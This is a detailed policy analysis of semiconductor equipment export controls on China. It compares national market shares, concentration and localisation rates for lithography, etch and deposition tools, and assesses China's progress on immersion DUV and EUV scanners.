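The table below uses CSET's figures for 2024. It gives Chinese shares for 2025 where Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET updated them in the analysis that Tavenner published. Figures marked "older", which cover several narrower types of tool, come from the Explorer's previous edition, as reported in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Lin dates that edition's data to around 2021, but ETO's record of changes suggests that most of it described 2019. A dash marks a missing figure.

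| Type of tool | Leading firms | US | Japan | Netherlands | China | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all kinds | ASML, Nikon | — | 17% | 79% | 0.2% | 2024; China 2025 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0% | older |
| Resist tracks | Screen, Tokyo Electron | — | 96% | — | — | older |
| Dry (plasma) etch | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 59% | 29% | — | 11% | 2024 |
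| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 16% | 72% | — | — | older |
| Deposition, all kinds | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 61% | 15% | 11% | 9.8% | 2024; China 2025 |
| Chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 78% | — | — | 7% | 2024 |
| Physical vapour deposition (mainly sputtering) | Applied Materials, NAURA | 86% | — | — | 10% | 2024 |
| Atomic layer deposition | — | — | — | — | under 1% | 2024 |
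| Rapid thermal processing | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco | 90% | — | — | — | older |
| Tube furnaces | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron | — | 84% | — | — | older |
| Ion implantation | American firms | largest | — | — | about 4% | US older; China estimated for 2025 |
| Planarization (polishing) | Applied Materials, Hwatsing | 60% | — | — | 12.6% | 2024; China 2025 |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA | largest | — | — | about 4% | 2025; China estimated |

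The two estimates of about 4% are calculated from localisation rates inside China, as explained below. The 90% American share of rapid thermal processing, which heats a wafer very briefly, overstates American ownership because the older data include Mattson as an American company. Japan's 84% share of tube furnaces is probably out of date too, since China gained eight percentage points in that segment between 2019 and 2024.

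China's recent gains are clearest in three categories. Its share of etching and cleaning equipment rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025. Its share of deposition equipment rose from 2% to 7% to 9.8% over the same years. In planarization, China gained eight points between 2019 and 2024, almost entirely through one company, Hwatsing, and reached 12.6% in 2025. Most of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, when its share went from 1.5% to almost 11%.

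Chinese suppliers' share of the lithography market barely changed and was still only 0.2% in 2025. In 2024 they had just 4% of sales of i-line scanners, an older type that fabs use for mature chips.

China's share of the deposition market differs greatly by method. NAURA, the Chinese toolmaker with the broadest product range, raised its share of physical vapour deposition from 1% to 10% in five years, but China's share of atomic layer deposition did not grow between 2019 and 2024. A fab making advanced chips cannot replace a missing atomic layer deposition tool with more physical vapour deposition tools, so China's lack of progress in atomic layer deposition matters more for export-control leverage than its average share across all deposition methods.

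A country can also hold a large share of a very small market. In 2024 China and Japan each held 35% of the market for dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist. The world spent about $300 million on these tools that year, compared with $18.5 billion on dry etch tools.

### Many firms, one government

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results:

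concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market with many small suppliers scores close to zero. Competition authorities apply the index to companies to see whether buyers have a choice. Calculating it by country as well is useful for export controls, because two rival companies may need licences from the same government.

In lithography the index is almost the same by country as by firm, because ASML accounts for nearly all of it. The Dutch and Japanese shares give an index by country of 79² + 17² = 6,530. If the whole Dutch share is counted as ASML's, the index by firm ranges from about 6,400, with Nikon and Canon splitting Japan's share equally, to 6,530, with Nikon holding all of it.

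For dry etch, by contrast, the index by country is 59² + 29² + 11² = 4,443. CSET's analysis does not divide the American share between Lam and Applied Materials, or the Japanese share between Tokyo Electron and Hitachi, so the index by firm can only be given as a range. If the companies in each national pair had equal sales, it would be about 2,200. If the larger company in each pair sold three times as much as the smaller, it would be about 2,800. It would approach the country figure only if the smaller companies sold almost nothing.

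A Chinese fab that wants a lower price for an etcher can therefore play Lam off against Applied Materials. If it needs an export licence, both companies have to apply to the same department in Washington. The clearest examples come from Lin's older figures for deposition. Applied Materials and Lam together had 91% of plasma-assisted chemical vapour deposition and 100% of electroplating tools. By country, electroplating scored 10,000, as high as EUV, although two companies were competing for the business. (ACM Research now sells electroplating machines as well, so the American lead is probably less complete than it was.)

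Broad categories can also make a lever look weaker than it is. Lin splits dry etch into machines for conducting films and machines for insulating films. American companies had 84% of conductor etch and Japanese companies 16%, which gives a country index of about 7,300, well above the figure for dry etch as a whole and above the figure for lithography as a whole. But it is fairer to compare conductor etch with individual kinds of scanner, which have higher indexes, about 8,400 for immersion and 10,000 for EUV.

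A tool's value as a lever depends on who the other suppliers are as well as on its index. Physical vapour deposition scores about 7,500 by country, higher than lithography, but its second-largest supplier is NAURA, which no allied government can stop from selling to Chinese fabs. In lithography the second-largest supplier country is Japan, which has its own controls. Acting together, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would control at least 96% of lithography sales, 88% of dry etch and 87% of deposition, on 2024 figures. The remaining share matters more than its size suggests, because a Chinese supplier with a tenth of the market already has factories, engineers and customers, and can expand from there if foreign competitors have to leave.

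ETO marks concentration by giving its darkest shade to any segment in which one country holds more than 75% of sales. On the 2024 figures, lithography gets the same shade as chemical vapour deposition, even though China was already the second-largest supplier in the latter, with 7%.

### Where Japan holds a veto

For some tools, the United States supplies little that it could withhold, so the decision to restrict them is mainly Japan's. By Lin's figures, Japanese companies supplied 84% of tube furnaces, which heat many wafers at once to grow or deposit films, and 72% of wet etching and cleaning equipment. Tokyo Electron alone supplied 60% of the equipment for dielectric etch, which is used on insulating films. The American company Lam supplied 36%, so a US ban alone would have removed about a third of the world's supply of those etchers.

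Japan's strongest position is in the tracks that apply and develop photoresist. Screen and Tokyo Electron made 96% of them, including all those suitable for EUV and advanced DUV work. A scanner cannot print on a wafer without photoresist, so Japan has more leverage over lithography than its modest share of scanner sales suggests. China makes simpler tracks, and its main supplier, Kingsemi, is gaining customers at home.

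In other segments Japanese companies are the smaller suppliers, but they could still undo an American control by backfilling. They have 29% of the dry etch market, compared with 59% for American companies. Tokyo Electron would only have to supply the Chinese fabs that Lam had lost, rather than replace Lam worldwide, provided that its machines could do the same jobs. A country with much less than half the market can therefore have an effective veto.

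Dutch cooperation is also useful outside lithography, because Dutch companies had 11% of all deposition equipment sales in 2024.

Japan's position in furnaces is no longer as secure at older nodes. Van Gerven reports that NAURA's oxidation and diffusion furnaces account for over 60% of the equipment on SMIC's 28 nm lines, presumably meaning over 60% of the furnaces. This shows that a local supplier can win a large share at a major customer while its world share remains small. But the figure covers only one chipmaker and one node, so it does not show that Japan has lost its ability to block more advanced production.

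### From world share to share of Chinese purchases

Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, and China buys only about a third of the world's equipment. A small share of the world market can therefore be a large share of the Chinese one. If Chinese companies sold nothing abroad, the conversion would be

domestic share of Chinese purchases = Chinese share of world sales ÷ China's share of world demand.

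Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026), a market research report, puts mainland China at 34.5% of world demand for wafer fab equipment in 2025. For etching and cleaning tools, dividing 10.2% by that share gives about 30%. The think tank Silverado (2026) puts China at about 37% of the wider equipment market, which also includes chip testing and packaging machines. Using that share instead would lower the result to 28%.

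The next table compares the results with three sets of estimates for the Chinese market. The first is from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). The second is from the research company MIR, and *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), published by 芯智讯, took it from a Nikkei report on falling Japanese sales. The third is from the Chinese industry association.

| Type of tool, 2025 | Chinese share of world sales | Converted to share of Chinese purchases | Yole Group | MIR, by value | Industry association |
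|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planarization | 12.6% | 37% | over 30% | — | — |
| Etch and clean | 10.2% | 30% | over 30% | etch 37%, cleaning 30% | over 40% (etch) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 28% | over 30% | — | over 40% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.6% | under 5% | — | 18% |

The converted shares agree well with Yole's and are not far from MIR's, which is reassuring because CSET's figures start from the world's toolmakers, while the other two describe spending in China. The conversion is still rough, because any Chinese exports would make the true domestic share lower than the calculated one, and because China's share of demand varies by type of tool. The EUV ban must make that share smaller in lithography.

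The two estimates in the first table come from reversing the calculation. Yole reports localisation rates of around 12% for ion implantation and for metrology and inspection, and multiplying 12% by 34.5% gives a world share of about 4%. Resist processing has a similar localisation rate, which suggests that Japan still has a strong position in tracks.

The conversion also shows that Chinese toolmakers gained more ground at home in 2025 than their world shares suggest. Chinese spending on equipment was flat, at $49.3 billion against $49.6 billion in 2024, according to 芯智讯. World spending rose from $117.1 billion to $135.1 billion, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Hits Record $135 Billion in 2025* (2026), so China's share of it fell from 42% to about 37%. In deposition, Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales rose only from 7.4% to 9.8%, but converted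 with these figures, their share of Chinese purchases rose from roughly 17% to 27%.

### Why 35% and 23% can describe the same year

The most widely repeated localisation rate for 2025 is 35% overall, up from 25% in 2024. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, describes it as a share of installed tools. Van Gerven attributes both figures to the industry association, and Tom's Hardware adds that the 2025 rate beat a government target of 30%. These reports probably repeat one or two original estimates, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are correct.

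A Korean newspaper report, 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, explains why other estimates are so much lower. It cites 2025 figures from the Chinese research firm JiWei, in which Chinese tools made up about 23% of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment but 35% of the machines in their fabs. MIR's overall figure for wafer-processing machines is close to the lower number, with a domestic share of 21% by value in 2025, up from 10% in 2021.

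Chinese machines are cheaper on average, mainly because Chinese companies sell few of the most expensive types. If JiWei's two rates covered the same set of machines, the average Chinese tool would cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one. One imported scanner can cost as much as many locally made cleaning machines, so it affects the spending figure far more than the count.

But the two rates may not cover the same machines. The higher rate is defined as a share of the equipment already in the fabs, which should change slowly. Fabs with 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, would have to add about 15 more in a year, all Chinese, to reach 35% without scrapping anything. If only half the new machines were Chinese, the fabs would need 67, an implausibly fast expansion. The jump from 25% to 35% makes more sense if the higher figure mostly describes machines installed during the year, or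 if the researchers surveyed different fabs each time.

The industry association's figures for individual tools are harder to accept as shares of spending. If Chinese companies supplied 40% of the etch and deposition equipment bought in China and had about 10% of world sales, China would account for only a quarter of world demand for these tools, yet its overall share of equipment demand is more than a third. The association is probably counting machines, or leaving out types that China does not make.

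Its 18% for lithography is even stranger. At China's usual share of demand, 18% of Chinese lithography spending would be about 6% of world sales, thirty times the share CSET found. The gap may be partly because Chinese lithography companies concentrate on machines for advanced packaging (joining finished chips closely together), which CSET counts separately. Counting machines rather than money could also explain some of it. Whatever the reason, the 18% is not evidence that Chinese fabs have replaced a comparable share of ASML's scanners. The association's 25% for metrology is also high, at about twice Yole's estimate.

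Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' combined share fit the lower range. Castellano (2026), in *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*, gives six leading Chinese companies 6.5% of the world market in 2025, up from 1.2% in 2021. Dividing by 34.5% produces a domestic share of about 19%. His figures need some caution because he puts the world market at $41.4 billion, while Yole puts it at $129 billion. He also writes that imports supplied 65% of Chinese equipment sales in 2025, which would leave the widely cited 35% for domestic suppliers, but elsewhere in the article he gives 65% as the five largest foreign suppliers' share of China's imports.

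For judging leverage, the rates by value better indicate how much business foreign suppliers still have, while the counts better indicate what equipment factories have installed. By either measure, no major category of wafer-processing tool comes close to the Senate bill's threshold of 75% of demand. Etch and deposition would still count as chokepoints under that test even if the association's figures were right.

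A country can be good at making chips and still have a low localisation rate. According to 이, Korean-made tools account for only about 20% of the equipment in South Korea's fabs, well below China's figure. South Korea can depend on imports because its suppliers' governments allow the sales. The rate therefore measures how exposed a country would be if those governments restricted exports to it.

### The requirement to buy half at home

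Beijing is trying to reduce that exposure by pushing chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. Van Gerven cites reports that a company must now source at least 50% of its new production equipment from Chinese makers to win approval for a fab expansion. Tom's Hardware describes the requirement as unofficial and says YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has already passed the threshold. Both accounts are second-hand, and it is unclear from either whether the 50% refers to the number of machines or their value.

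If Chinese tools cost 55% as much as foreign ones on average, a fab that bought equal numbers of each would spend only about 35% of its equipment budget on Chinese tools. To spend half its budget on Chinese tools, it would need to buy almost two of them for every foreign one.

The requirement also makes localisation rates harder to interpret. Before Beijing intervened, a chipmaker that chose a Chinese etcher presumably thought it good enough for the price. Now it may buy the same etcher to obtain a permit, then use it for an undemanding step and keep imported machines for the difficult ones. Such sales raise the Chinese share but don't prove that the etcher can replace an imported one.

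Castellano estimates that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm without EUV would need 20 immersion scanners, 350 etchers and 175 chemical vapour deposition machines. Scanners make up less than 4% of these 545 machines. If officials measure compliance by the number of machines, the fab could import every scanner and still meet the requirement by buying 273 Chinese etchers and deposition tools, just over half the total.

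## Engineering evidence: lithography as the standard of comparison

Scanners are a small share of the machines in a fab, but China has had more trouble making them for itself than any other kind. A state-owned company in Shanghai began building immersion scanners in 2026. No chipmaker is yet known to use them in volume.

### Why scanners are hard to copy

A scanner has to produce very pure light, focus it almost perfectly and move the wafer beneath it at high speed without losing its place. In an EUV machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, even air, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and mirrors steer it instead of lenses. Zeiss makes the mirrors. McGuire writes that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest flaw would be less than two centimetres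 tall. In ASML's newest EUV model, the stage that carries the wafer checks and adjusts its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

Immersion scanners work without tin plasma or a vacuum, but they need nearly flawless lenses and must line up each new pattern with the one below it. The alignment error, called overlay, is 2.5 nm for ASML's NXT:1980i, the immersion model most common in China, when different machines print the two layers.

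ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A Chinese competitor can't simply order from the same companies. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, and it owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. ASML's contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to other firms.

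The knowledge is spread just as widely. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. Hiring a few ASML engineers would therefore give a competitor only part of what it needs. Even so, members of China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff.

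A finished machine then needs years of adjustment in a working fab. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. The two chipmakers and Intel invested in ASML to keep the work going. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, argues that the supply chain and three decades of production data from customers are a bigger barrier for China than the equipment itself. The pseudonymous engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) writes in *Lithography War* that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, but even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. Fabs could resist a good Chinese scanner too, unless Beijing made them use it.

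### The immersion scanner from Shanghai

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, was founded in 2002 but has had sustained sales only of i-line machines. Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei, moved faster and had an immersion scanner in testing at SMIC by September 2025.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), relied on one anonymous source to name the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has existed since August 2023 and has absorbed teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It has no website and has published nothing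 about its work.

The planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 is small for "mass production", given that ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in the supply of critical components, many of which still come from Japan. Future export controls could therefore hold back the Chinese scanner too.

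The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could make 7 nm chips, and in theory 5 nm chips, with multi-patterning. Aishengna has not disclosed the machine's overlay or how many wafers it processes per hour, which largely determine whether multi-patterning would be practical. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version to an ASML model from 2008. Reuters' source said the new machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

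Reports conflict on whether any machines have reached customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five and that trials in fabs had begun. Three months later, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) said that the new tools were not ready for production and that leading chipmakers might receive a machine later in the year. The reports may differ partly because some count earlier test machines, of which Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three by late 2025. Either way, the expected customers, SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, would use the first machines for trials.

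Sceptics have good grounds for caution. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese companies and local governments exaggerate their progress to win money and recognition. That applies less to Aishengna, which has announced nothing, though this also leaves outsiders with little to check. Even *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026), an optimistic article in the state newspaper China Daily, acknowledged that it takes years to get a new scanner working on a production line without losing too many chips.

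Forecasts for the next stage differ by several years. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. In one method, it matches China's 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007 technology. From that point, ASML took 8 years to ship a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 to make 7 nm chips commercially, which gives a range of 2033 to 2036 for China. A second method, based on the history of the whole industry, gives 2032 to 2038. Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about China and expect high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

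The two forecasts may be compatible, because China could build many immersion scanners for 28 nm chips well before it could reliably make 7 nm chips on them. The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, before the news about Aishengna, but it already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027. The forecast's main weakness is that it relies on the history of one company, ASML. China can skip ASML's dead ends, though its suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's had.

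### An EUV prototype without chips

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype earlier that year. The prototype produces EUV light, but Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. The team reportedly built it partly from components of older ASML machines and from parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. Huawei coordinates the wider programme, which involves more than 3,000 researchers.

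The light source is one of the main obstacles. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. At the lower power, each exposure would take about six times as long if nothing else changed, so the scanner would process far fewer wafers.

Beijing aims to make chips on the prototype by 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. The AI Futures Project puts commercial production later, between 2037 and 2044. UBS does not expect a viable Chinese alternative within a decade. It studied patents for lasers and light sources and concluded that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Patents are an imperfect guide to a secret programme, which may withhold its best work. But UBS and the AI Futures Project used different evidence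 and still agree that commercial Chinese EUV is at least a decade away.

### Could an all-Chinese fab get past 90 nm?

In his November 2025 testimony, McGuire said that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90 nm node, which the industry first commercialised in 2004. His source was a newspaper article about AMIES, a lithography spin-off of SMEE. That limit seems to be SMEE's, since its most advanced shipping scanner, the SSA600, is a 90 nm tool. His estimate is therefore not evidence that Chinese etch or deposition tools would also hold a fab back at 90 nm.

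When McGuire testified, 90 nm may have overstated SMEE's capability. Tom's Hardware describes the SSA600 as in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project says that sales were negligible and that SMEE still struggled to supply production-ready machines. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in the fab.

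Multi-patterning could in principle let a fab print finer features than its scanner can in a single exposure, but the fab would still have to align each layer with the next, and SMEE's machines may not be accurate enough. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with an overlay error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's NXT:1980i. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives 1.5 nm for ASML's newer NXT:2100i.

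Aishengna's scanner could make McGuire's estimate out of date. If it passes its trials, a fab could make 28 nm chips on a Chinese scanner, though one with some foreign parts. The fab would probably also need imported photoresist, because Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion type, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Senior figures in China's chip industry have proposed consolidating a self-reliant 28 nm production system and starting trials of a fully domestic 7 nm line, probably by 2030.

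For now, 90 nm is a fair estimate of the demonstrated capability of Chinese scanners, but it could understate that capability within a few years. The estimate also assumes a fab that relies on Chinese scanners. Leading Chinese chipmakers don't have to build one, because they can combine Chinese etchers and deposition tools with the ASML scanners they already own.

### The best single lever, with several hundred exceptions

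Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET conclude from the market shares described above that "lithography remains the critical chokepoint". In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) similarly argue that scanners are "an optimal choke point" because making logic chips is the hardest part of China's AI hardware effort to replicate and lithography is the most concentrated point in that supply chain.

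McGuire puts less weight on lithography alone. He calls controls on chipmaking equipment as a whole the most decisive American lever, and describes advanced etch, deposition and metrology tools as feats of engineering no less astonishing than scanners. But Chinese companies already sell etch and deposition tools in quantity, so not all chipmaking tools are equally hard for China to make. The record so far supports CSET's view of which tools are hardest for China to replace.

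Withholding more scanners may not do the most to reduce China's chip output, because China already has so many. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which favours tighter controls, estimates that Chinese chipmakers received 343 immersion scanners between 2012 and early 2026. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports the estimate, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives a breakdown. The total includes 270 NXT:1980i machines, 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. All three models can make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. Nobody outside China knows how many of the machines still run.

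Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, by the same estimate. ASML's published accounts can't confirm those numbers. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate about 90 for 2024, by taking 70% of the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide. The two estimates may share sources, so their agreement is only modest support for the 2024 figure.

The Dutch government had required a licence for the NXT:1980i since September 2024. If the 2025 estimate is right, the requirement barely reduced sales in its first full year, presumably because officials approved most applications. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Congress that Chinese firms buy such machines for older chips, then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines. It also said that all of China's advanced AI chips depend on immersion scanners.

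Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. Their inputs allow a rough check. A scanner running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour makes 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 scanners make about 217 million. A 7 nm wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps. If 12 of these need two to four exposures each, the total is at least 92 to 116 passes, and the 90 scanners could process at most 1.9–2.4 million wafers a year. Using older scanners for the coarser layers would raise that limit, while repairs and slower running would lower it.

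Even the lower figure is far above what Huawei needs for its AI chips. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer. If each wafer yielded only ten good dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers, less than a tenth of what those 90 scanners could process in theory. The same scanners are also needed for other chips, but a shortage of scanners is probably not the main limit on Huawei's output today. Poor yields, memory supply and other equipment are more likely limits.

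The lack of EUV still makes every advanced wafer more expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab uses 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, and they cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. China can make advanced chips with its immersion scanners, but at a cost few commercial chipmakers would accept.

### Two standards for the other tools

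"Lithography" therefore covers two controls of very different strength.

| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | ASML only | ASML (98.7% of 2024 sales) and Nikon |
| Complete foreign machines delivered to China | None | About 343 |
| New sales to China | Blocked since 2019 | Licence required; some approved |
| Chinese machine | Prototype that has not exposed a wafer | About five planned for 2026, for trials |
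| Commercial use of Chinese machines, AI Futures Project | 2037–2044, for 5 nm | 2032–2038, for 7 nm |
| UBS forecast | Nothing viable within a decade | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years |

The EUV ban denies China the tools almost completely. Few other equipment bans could do the same, because Chinese fabs already own foreign etchers, deposition machines and inspection tools, and Chinese companies make versions of many of them. Immersion DUV is the more realistic comparison for most of this equipment. Restricting new immersion scanners, as the MATCH Act would, limits how far China can expand, but the scanners it already has can keep printing as long as someone can maintain them.

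Partial denial may also have an advantage. @lithos_graphein argues that continued sales of some ASML scanners keep Chinese competitors out of the market, because a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to help a local company improve an inferior machine. The AI Futures Project agrees that an ASML scanner is overwhelmingly the better economic choice for any Chinese fab that can get one. For etchers and deposition tools, by contrast, American controls have already pushed Chinese chipmakers towards local suppliers, which gain the factory experience that Chinese scanner makers still lack.

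## Engineering evidence: etch and deposition

According to Khan and colleagues, the United States took dry etchers off its control list in 2016 because it recognised that China was competitive in them. In 2021 Khan and colleagues still classed atomic layer etchers as a chokepoint. Both judgements were reasonable, because etch and deposition each include many kinds of machine, and a company that builds the easiest kind of etcher well may be years away from building the hardest.

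### Four kinds of etch

Plasma etchers drive ions at the wafer. *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the annual report of China's leading etch company, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC, 中微公司), describes the two main designs. Capacitively coupled machines produce high-energy ions, which suit hard insulating films (dielectrics) and deep holes. Inductively coupled machines produce lower-energy ions and spread them very evenly, which suits softer or thinner materials.

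For ordinary etching of conductors and dielectrics, a fab needs vertical walls, the same etch rate across the wafer and a clean stop at the film below. Atomic layer etchers meet the tightest tolerances by alternating gases so that each cycle removes roughly one layer of atoms. Khan and colleagues found no Chinese machine of this kind. By the end of 2025 AMEC had built a laboratory prototype that could etch silicon oxide and silicon nitride this way, and planned to begin process tests in early 2026. Lam Research is further ahead. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, said in remarks carried by the investor site LongPort that Lam's newest conductor etcher, Aqara, had already won orders for a generation of DRAM about to enter mass production.

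The memory holes in 3D NAND, along whose walls the memory cells form, are much harder to etch. AMEC puts their depth-to-width ratio at 40:1 to 60:1 or higher. At 60:1, a hole 100 nm wide is 6 micrometres deep. Ions have to travel that far without hitting the sides, fresh gas has to reach the bottom, and waste has to get out. If the hole bends or narrows, the lower cells behave differently from the upper ones. Each generation adds more films and so needs deeper holes.

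Cryogenic etching chills the wafer to well below freezing, which makes deep holes easier to etch. In a warmer etch, fluorocarbon gases coat the hole's walls with a protective polymer that can clog the narrow opening. In the cold, the etching chemicals stick more readily to the bottom of the hole and the walls need less protection, so the etch runs faster and the hole stays straighter. Chiang and Hsiao report in *Lam Research ramps up ultra-low temperature etching for next-generation 1,000-layer NAND* that Lam has announced stable mass production of its third-generation machine.

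AMEC is at an earlier stage. TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026) reports that the company launched the Primo XD-RIE, for aspect ratios of 70:1 to 90:1, in September 2026. Electronics For You, a trade magazine, adds that the machine etches at low temperature. The launch came about five months after the House sponsors of the MATCH Act dropped their countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers. AMEC also sells the Nanova LUX-Cryo, which it says is already in volume production, but that machine belongs to the gentler, inductively coupled family, so its success is poor evidence that AMEC has caught up with Lam in etching deep memory holes.

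In the newest logic transistors, known as gate-all-around, the gate wraps around thin sheets of silicon. To make the sheets, the fab grows alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium with a selective etch. This step is difficult because the etch has to work sideways into very thin gaps without removing the silicon. Selectivity is the rate at which the etch removes silicon-germanium divided by the rate at which it removes silicon. At a selectivity of 100:1, removing 20 nm of silicon-germanium also removes 0.2 nm of silicon, compared with about 0.03 nm at 700:1.

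AMEC shipped its first high-selectivity machine, the Primo Domingo, in October 2026. DIGITIMES's *News tagged AMEC* (2026) describes the customer as a major Chinese semiconductor research organisation, so the machine is not yet making chips for sale. Seyfferth (2026), in *AMEC liefert die erste Ätzanlage für 3D-Chips an einen Kunden in China*, mentions a laboratory figure of 700:1, presumably the machine's selectivity. Applied Materials already has a selective molybdenum etcher in volume use, which separates the metal lines that control each layer of a 3D NAND chip (杨, *应用材料公司推出新型沉积与蚀刻设备，助力3D芯片制程突破*).

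High-bandwidth memory requires another etch, for the through-silicon vias that connect its stacked DRAM chips. These holes are typically several micrometres wide, so almost any scanner can print them. The etcher must cut through tens of micrometres of silicon, leaving smooth walls and reaching the same depth everywhere, because a hole that stops short makes no connection. *Syndion Product Family*, Lam's web page for its deep-etch machines, emphasizes this uniformity across the wafer. Deposition tools then line the holes with insulation and metal. A country with plenty of scanners but without these etch and deposition tools could still struggle to stack memory, although it would need the scanners to make the DRAM chips.

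### Five ways to add a film

In sputtering, atoms travel in fairly straight lines from the metal block to the wafer, so they pile up around the top of a deep hole and leave its lower walls thinly covered. According to AMEC's annual report, fabs once sputtered the titanium nitride lining that goes under tungsten contacts, but increasingly switched to atomic layer deposition as the contacts became narrower and deeper. Sputtering is still important for the thin copper seed layer on which fabs grow a chip's wiring. Khan and colleagues credited NAURA, the main Chinese supplier, with sputtering tools for key materials at 28 nm and above.

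Plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition uses plasma to make gases react at a lower temperature, which protects the structures already on the wafer. For 3D NAND, the machine lays down hundreds of films, and small errors add up. Suppose a chip has 200 pairs of films, each pair 50 nm thick. If the films are 1% thicker at the wafer's edge than at its centre, the finished stack is 100 nm taller there, the height of two pairs. The etcher then has to cut holes of different depths at the same time, so the fab's choice of deposition machine affects how difficult the etch will be.

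Atomic layer deposition avoids much of this unevenness. The machine lets in a gas that stops sticking once it has covered the surface, clears the chamber, then lets in a second gas that reacts with the first. The number of cycles sets the film's thickness, so the coating can be uniform even on the walls of a deep hole. The process is slow because each cycle adds only about a tenth of a nanometre. ASM International of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron and Kokusai led the field in Khan and colleagues' data. 杨 reports that Applied Materials has since added a machine that uses microwave plasma to deposit silicon nitride evenly in complex structures, and that leading chipmakers are already using it in volume.

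Epitaxy grows a film whose atoms continue the crystal pattern of the silicon below. Gate-all-around transistors begin with epitaxial layers, so faults in the crystal or in the proportion of germanium remain in the finished transistor. The wafer surface must also be exceptionally clean. Applied Materials and ASM International led high-temperature chemical vapour deposition, the group of processes that includes epitaxy. Khan and colleagues found no Chinese supplier.

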